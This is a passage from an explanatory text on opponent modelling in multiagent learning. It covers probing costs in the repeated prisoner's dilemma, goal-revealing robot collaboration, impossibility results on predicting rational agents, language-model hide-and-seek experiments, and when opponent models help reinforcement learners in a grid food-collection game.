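The proof relies on each game having its own unknown structure. With three candidates per game, ten games allow 59,049 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but 40 games allow about 10¹⁹, which is too many to check. In many real cases, such as traffic on a road network, the structure stays the same from day to day. If the learner has a short list of candidate structures and knows that one of them applies throughout, it can solve the linear problem once for each candidate.

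## What happens when an agent must learn the model during the interaction?

Most of the methods described so far fit a model to a record that already exists. A negotiator or a card player usually has to create the record while playing, and so keeps repeating the same loop:

1. *Predict.* The learner uses its current model to estimate the probability of each action the other agent might take.
2. *Plan.* It works out which of its own actions would be best, given those probabilities.
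3. *Act.* It takes that action.
4. *Observe.* It sees what the other agent did and, in many games, its own payoff.
5. *Update.* It adds the observation to the record and adjusts the model.

The planning step affects what the learner can find out, because it determines which situations come up. Suppose the learner cooperates in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional cooperator will cooperate every time, and so will an unforgiving player, who cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Their records will be identical no matter how many rounds are played. The learner predicts every move correctly but still doesn't know whether the other player would punish a defection.

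A wrong model can persist in the same way. A learner that expects to be exploited will defect from the start, so an opponent playing tit-for-tat will defect in return, as the learner predicted.

### The cost of a probe

The learner can escape this by *probing*, which means taking an action partly to see the response. Probing can greatly reduce the learner's total score. For example, a learner might play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which a player scores 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The learner believes the other agent is either an unconditional cooperator or an unforgiving player.

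If the learner cooperates throughout, it earns 300 against either one. If it defects in round one, it should carry on defecting whichever type it faces, because the cooperator doesn't mind and the unforgiving player can't be won back. This earns 500 against the cooperator but only 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 against the unforgiving player. With a probability p that the other agent is the cooperator, probing pays if

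500p + 104(1 − p) > 300

which means that p must be above 196/396, or about 49.5%. At p = 0.6, probing earns an average of 341.6. A learner who knew the type in advance would average 420, so finding out the hard way costs about 78 points.

How much the learner loses by testing the other agent depends mostly on whether the damage can be undone. Suppose the other agent might also be playing tit-for-tat. The learner could then test it more carefully by defecting in round one and cooperating in round two. If the other agent ignored the defection, the learner defects from round three onwards. If it retaliated, the learner cooperates once more to see whether the other agent forgives, and stops cooperating only if it doesn't.

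| Learner's plan | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Unforgiving player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Defect throughout | 500 | 104 | 104 |
| Careful test | 498 | 299 | 102 |

Against tit-for-tat, the learner loses only one point by making the careful test. If it could rule out the unforgiving player, the test would be worth making even if the chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator were only 0.6%. If all three types are equally likely, the learner averages 299.7 points with the test, almost exactly what it gets by always cooperating.

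Carmel and Markovitch (1998) built a learner that makes this kind of calculation. It keeps a probability distribution over several models of the opponent and looks ahead to estimate how much each action would contribute in the long run to its payoff and its knowledge of the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this method did better than other ways of exploring.

A common but cruder method, acting at random now and then, would struggle here. If the learner normally cooperates but picks a move at random in one round out of ten, it defects about once in 20 rounds. Against the unforgiving player, it will almost certainly set off the punishment at some point, and it then earns about 142 on average even if it responds as well as it can. The learner loses payoff because it probes without first checking whether the probe is worthwhile. Random moves similarly reduced payoffs in the online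 poker tests described earlier.

A learner can also limit its losses. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) presents a learner that plays near-optimally against opponents with bounded memory and is *safe*, meaning that against any opponent it earns close to what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself only 1 point per round, so a safe learner can still miss out on 200 points by provoking someone who would have cooperated.

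### Cheaper probes

Some informative actions are also useful. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) studies a robot that helps a person cook one of 30 meals without being told which. Many recipes begin with the same steps, so a robot that only watches can stay uncertain for a long time. The robot in the study instead tries to create *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would act differently.

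Suppose the robot thinks the person is making either oatmeal or a parfait. It fetches a spoon, which suits both. The person now has to fetch something more specific, which is salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait. If each kind of cook takes the expected ingredient 90% of the time, seeing the sugar raises the probability of a parfait from 50% to 90%. At each turn, the robot works as follows:

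1. It imagines sequences of its own actions and the person's likely replies, up to four moves ahead.
2. It scores each sequence on how many recipes its own actions would still suit, and on how much the person's replies would tell it about the recipe.
3. It takes the first action of the best sequence, watches what the person does, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In simulations, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody did anything unnecessary. With this method, the robot and the simulated person needed 0.7 extra steps. They needed 7.0 extra steps with a method that gave more weight to immediate information, and 11.0 with one that updated its beliefs but didn't steer the person. With an earlier version of the robot's method, which ignored what had already happened, they needed 9.5. The robot would then fetch a glass and a mixing spoon, for example, although no recipe on the list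 used both.

This was easier with the simulated cooks than it would be in a real kitchen, because they followed valid recipes from a list the robot knew and never changed their minds. The tests with a physical robot covered two meals, and one of the researchers acted as the cook.

Ghose and colleagues also had a robot play hide-and-seek. It caught the hider sooner when it steered towards decision points than when it searched at random or gave chase whenever the hider was in view. Because the game is competitive, however, a hider who understood the method could make misleading moves at the points the robot was watching most closely.

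The same trade-off exists when the learner infers a utility function. *Fisher information* is a standard measure of how much a probe reveals, and *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* applies it to a follower that makes logit choices. Suppose a shop wants to know how much a customer values a product. If the customer buys at a given price with probability p, the information from one visit is λ² × p(1 − p), where λ is the rationality parameter. This is largest when the customer is equally likely to buy or not (p = 0.5). At a price so low that the customer buys 95% of the time, the shop needs about five times as many visits to learn as much.

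The most informative price may not be the most profitable one, so the paper includes a second method that weighs information against the leader's costs. When those costs are quadratic, the leader's policy approaches the best one as play continues.

### When the other agent is learning too

So far the other agent has had a fixed policy, even if that policy reacts to what the learner does. If the other agent is running the same loop, its policy depends on its current model of the learner, so every move the learner makes can change the policy it is trying to predict. Discounting old observations helps with slow drift, but it doesn't help much if the other agent changes its policy in response to the learner's last move.

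Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that two agents playing a repeated game can learn to predict each other under certain conditions. Foster and Young (2001) summarise the result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the other's possible policies for the whole game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. If each distribution contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives the other player's actual policy some positive probability, however small, then with probability one both players learn to predict each other's actions. Since each plays a best response, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

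Even a tiny starting weight on the true policy is enough to limit the learner's bad forecasts. Suppose the true policy is deterministic and starts with a weight of one in a million. Whenever the learner assigns a probability of one half or less to the action the agent then takes, Bayes' rule at least doubles the true policy's weight. The weight can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 19 times, however long the game lasts.

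"Learning to predict" here means learning to predict what other players do only in the situations that actually arise. Two players who cooperate because they fear retaliation therefore meet this definition fully without ever finding out whether the other would retaliate.

#### Why the grain of truth is hard to supply

John Nachbar objected that players may have no sensible way to meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In matching pennies, for example, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. Suppose neither knows the other's exact payoffs, both care only about the current round, and each believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability.

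Each player's forecast will almost always make one side of the coin look slightly better, and a player who maximises expected payoff then plays that side for certain. As the forecasts shift, each player switches between playing heads for certain and playing tails for certain. Neither player uses a fixed probability, so each one's actual policy is one the other did not consider possible. Two players who use fictitious play have the same problem.

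Adding the missing policies to the players' beliefs doesn't obviously fix the problem. If A considers that B might be a fictitious player, A's best response is to outguess a fictitious player, and B's beliefs now lack that policy. According to Foster and Young, Nachbar argues that in games like this it is difficult to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses.

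#### The impossibility result

Foster and Young go further by allowing any beliefs and any learning rule. Their theorem applies to two-player games that are close to zero-sum and whose equilibria require both players to randomise over all their actions. Before play begins, each payoff gets a small random adjustment from a continuous range, and only the player who receives that payoff knows the result. The players are perfectly rational, may discount future payoffs at any rate above zero, and learn only from observed actions. Then, for almost all payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other, in the sense that the player's average squared forecasting error does not shrink to zero. Play also fails to settle near a Nash equilibrium.

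For players who care only about the current round, the argument is short:

1. If A's forecast makes heads even slightly better than tails, A plays heads for certain.
2. If B forecasts well, B sees this coming and plays tails for certain. But A chose heads because A expected heads from B, so A's forecast was wrong. The same thing happens with any other pair of certain actions.
3. For both forecasts to be right, at least one player must therefore randomise. A perfectly rational player does this only when the two options are exactly equal.
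4. Exact equality has probability zero.

To see why the last step holds, suppose B loses 1 when the coins match, wins 1 when it plays heads against A's tails, and wins 1.003 when it plays tails against A's heads. B is indifferent only if it forecasts that A will play heads with probability exactly 2/4.003. B's forecast comes from its learning rule and the record of play, and a record of a given length allows only a finite number of forecasts. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that makes B indifferent will almost never equal one of those forecasts.

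The full proof is longer because players who care about the future could follow more complicated plans. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well for long enough, both must randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero. Even knowing exactly how likely each kind of opponent is doesn't help, because beliefs that are right about opponents in general can still be wrong about almost every particular opponent.

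This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which applies only if both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If that condition held in Foster and Young's games, both players would learn to predict each other's actions. That almost never happens, so the condition must almost always fail there.

#### How far the limits reach

The impossibility result matters less when players can settle on fixed actions. Two hunters who keep hunting stag together forecast each other correctly, and neither wants to change. Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game if the payoff adjustments follow a bell curve, but then failure has only some positive probability. Adjustments drawn from a bell curve can be large enough to turn any game into something like matching pennies, though such large adjustments may be very rare.

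The proof also depends heavily on perfect rationality. Suppose B makes logit choices with a rationality parameter of 5 and expects A to play heads half the time. With the payoffs above, B then plays tails 50.2% of the time, whereas a perfectly rational B would always play tails. If A forecasts 50%, A is very nearly right. Players who make small mistakes can be easier to forecast than players who never do, at least in games like this one.

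The theorem also applies only to the players' own forecasts. An outside observer may still be able to predict their average behaviour, as with fictitious play.

### Language models playing hide-and-seek

Experimenters who know an adaptive opponent's rule can test each part of the loop separately. Xie and colleagues had language models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker earns 1 for choosing the same place as the hider and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Some opponents followed simple rules, such as repeating an action that had won and changing one that had lost ("win-stay, lose-shift"). Others reasoned about the model. The simplest of these estimated how often the model took each action, and those at higher levels assumed that the model was also making estimates about them.

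Training on labelled moves helped Qwen2.5-7B considerably. Against an opponent two levels up, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to 2.3 per match, which means its share of rounds won rose from 36.5% to 52.3%. But a similarly trained model, whose poor forecasts the first section described, was also bad at reporting what the opponent believed. Its reports had a mean squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for always answering 50%.

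A more accurate forecast does not always bring a higher payoff, because the best move here depends only on which action is more likely. If the opponent goes left 90% of the time, a seeker who estimates 51% makes the right choice despite a very poor forecast. If the true figure is 51% and the seeker estimates 49%, the forecast is excellent but the choice is wrong, although the mistake reduces the expected payoff only slightly.

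An agent can also earn high payoffs by learning to beat one kind of opponent. After reinforcement learning, one version of Qwen scored 38.3 as seeker against win-stay, lose-shift, winning 88% of rounds, but it scored 1.0 against the two-level opponent and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. In another run, Xie and colleagues rewarded accurate probabilities and consistent answers. The model learned to plan from its predictions, and its stated forecast, best response and final move agreed with one another at least 99% of the time, but its forecasts were less accurate than always predicting 50%.

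Having a model write down a prediction before it acts doesn't reliably help either. Doing so raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against the two-level opponent by 9.0 points per match, but had no clear effect when it was the seeker. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's scores by 27 to 32 points, although the prompts in those older runs also differed in other ways.

#### Being told and finding out

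Qwen was much better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. Xie and colleagues trained it to forecast the opponent's action probabilities from recorded matches and a description of the opponent's type and settings. Its mean squared error on a new set of matches was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 with the match history alone. Extra training that left the description out of half the examples reduced the error on history alone by about a third, compared with the same amount of extra training that always included it. The gain came from opponents that reasoned about the model, and forecasts of the simplest learner got worse.

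GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probabilities almost perfectly, with 96% within 0.001 of the right answer. When it had to work from the history instead, its error was 0.059. A smaller predictor trained for this task reached an error of 0.019 from the same histories, so they contained useful information that GPT-5.4 failed to extract. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller predictor, because it was trained on this family of opponents and GPT-5.4 was not.

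GPT-5.4 made better choices when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs. In a control test, they gave it beliefs from other matches instead, and its expected loss per decision was 0.30 points higher. This suggests that the content of the beliefs mattered.

These forecasting tests used recorded matches, most of them ten rounds long, so a forecast could not affect what happened next. They isolate how well past moves can be used to predict later ones, but they don't show whether better forecasts would remain better in live play against an opponent that reacts to them. A game with only two actions also makes it hard to distinguish a model of the opponent's beliefs from a simple habit that happens to win.

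### When modelling pays

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) compares learners with and without a model of the opponent under a range of conditions. Two agents race to collect food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each sees only the squares within a radius of two ("thick fog") or five ("thin fog"), and can't see through walls. One map has five pieces of food close together, and the other has seven spread out behind walls. Both maps are symmetrical, so equally good players should average 2.5 pieces each on the first and 3.5 on the second.

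The opponent model predicts where the other agent is heading, which makes it a simple relative of utility reconstruction. It works as follows:

1. A neural network reads the learner's last 50 observations and produces a heatmap, which gives each square a probability of being the opponent's destination.
2. A second network takes in the heatmap along with what the learner can see, and estimates the value of each move.
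3. After each game, the program looks up where the opponent next found food and uses that square as the correct answer for the moves leading up to it.

Petran and Edelkamp trained the first network in advance on games between simple programs. When both networks started from scratch, the early heatmaps were noise, so the second network learned to ignore them and rarely went back to using them. An agent that starts with a useless model may therefore never benefit from a better one.

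#### Steadier training

The clearest benefit was that training failed less often. The learners used one of two versions of reinforcement learning. The one-step version calculates the value of a move from the next reward plus the network's own estimate of what will follow. The three-step version uses the next three actual rewards before adding that estimate, which makes it more stable.

With one-step training and no opponent model, learning went badly in three of the four combinations of map and fog. On the sparse map in thin fog, the learner finished all three training runs with only 37–46% of its fair share against the opponent it had trained with. On the dense map in thick fog, it got 47–68%. With the opponent model, no run collapsed, and none on the dense map fell below 80% of the fair share.

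With three-step training, both learners did reasonably well. On the sparse map, the learner with a model got 95% of its fair share in thick fog and almost 100% in thin fog, while the learner without one got 77–88%.

#### Switching the model off

To test whether the learner used the predictions during play, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heatmap after training. The next table shows the results on the sparse map. Each number is the pieces of food collected per game by the learner trained with a model, minus the pieces collected by the learner trained without one. The "greedy" opponent, which both learners had trained against, heads for the nearest food unless it estimates that the learner is closer. The "simple" opponent goes to a randomly chosen piece of food. The "tracker" sees the whole map and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does.

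| Opponent | Fog | Three-step, heatmap on | Three-step, heatmap off | One-step, heatmap on | One-step, heatmap off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Simple | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Simple | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

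With three-step training, the advantage disappeared in five of the six cases when the heatmap was turned off, so the learner was relying on the predictions while it played. With one-step training, much of the advantage remained, apparently because the model had helped the learner acquire a better policy that it could follow without the predictions. The thick-fog results for one-step training leave out a run in which the learner without a model collapsed, so they probably understate the model's benefit.

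The drop in performance from switching off the heatmap exaggerates the value of the information, because the network had never trained with a blank heatmap and may have reacted badly to it. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from modelling the opponent. The heatmap summarises 50 past observations that the other learner never received, so some of the gain may come just from having a memory. A comparison with a learner that had the same history but no predictions would help settle this.

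#### Where the advantage vanishes

Petran and Edelkamp identify several conditions under which a well-trained learner gains little from the model:

- *The opponent is following the learner.* Food collectors have destinations that the learner can't see directly, but the tracker's plans depend on where the learner is, which the learner already knows. With three-step training, the advantage against the tracker was close to zero.
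- *Food is plentiful.* On the dense map, a learner that loses one race can quickly reach another piece. Wherever the learner without a model trained successfully, the model added at most 0.23 pieces per game.
- *The learner can see enough already.* Against the greedy opponent, blanking the heatmap cost the three-step learner 1.10 pieces per game in thick fog but only 0.48 in thin fog.
- *A simpler aid does the same job.* When both learners had a running map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the advantage in thin fog on the sparse map fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces. In thick fog it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

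Each condition had three training runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, the advantage of 0.12 against the tracker in thick fog had a standard deviation of 0.39 across runs.

All three opponents followed fixed rules. Petran and Edelkamp also tried self-play, where the opponent learns too, in preliminary experiments on a version of the game without fog, but training did not converge.
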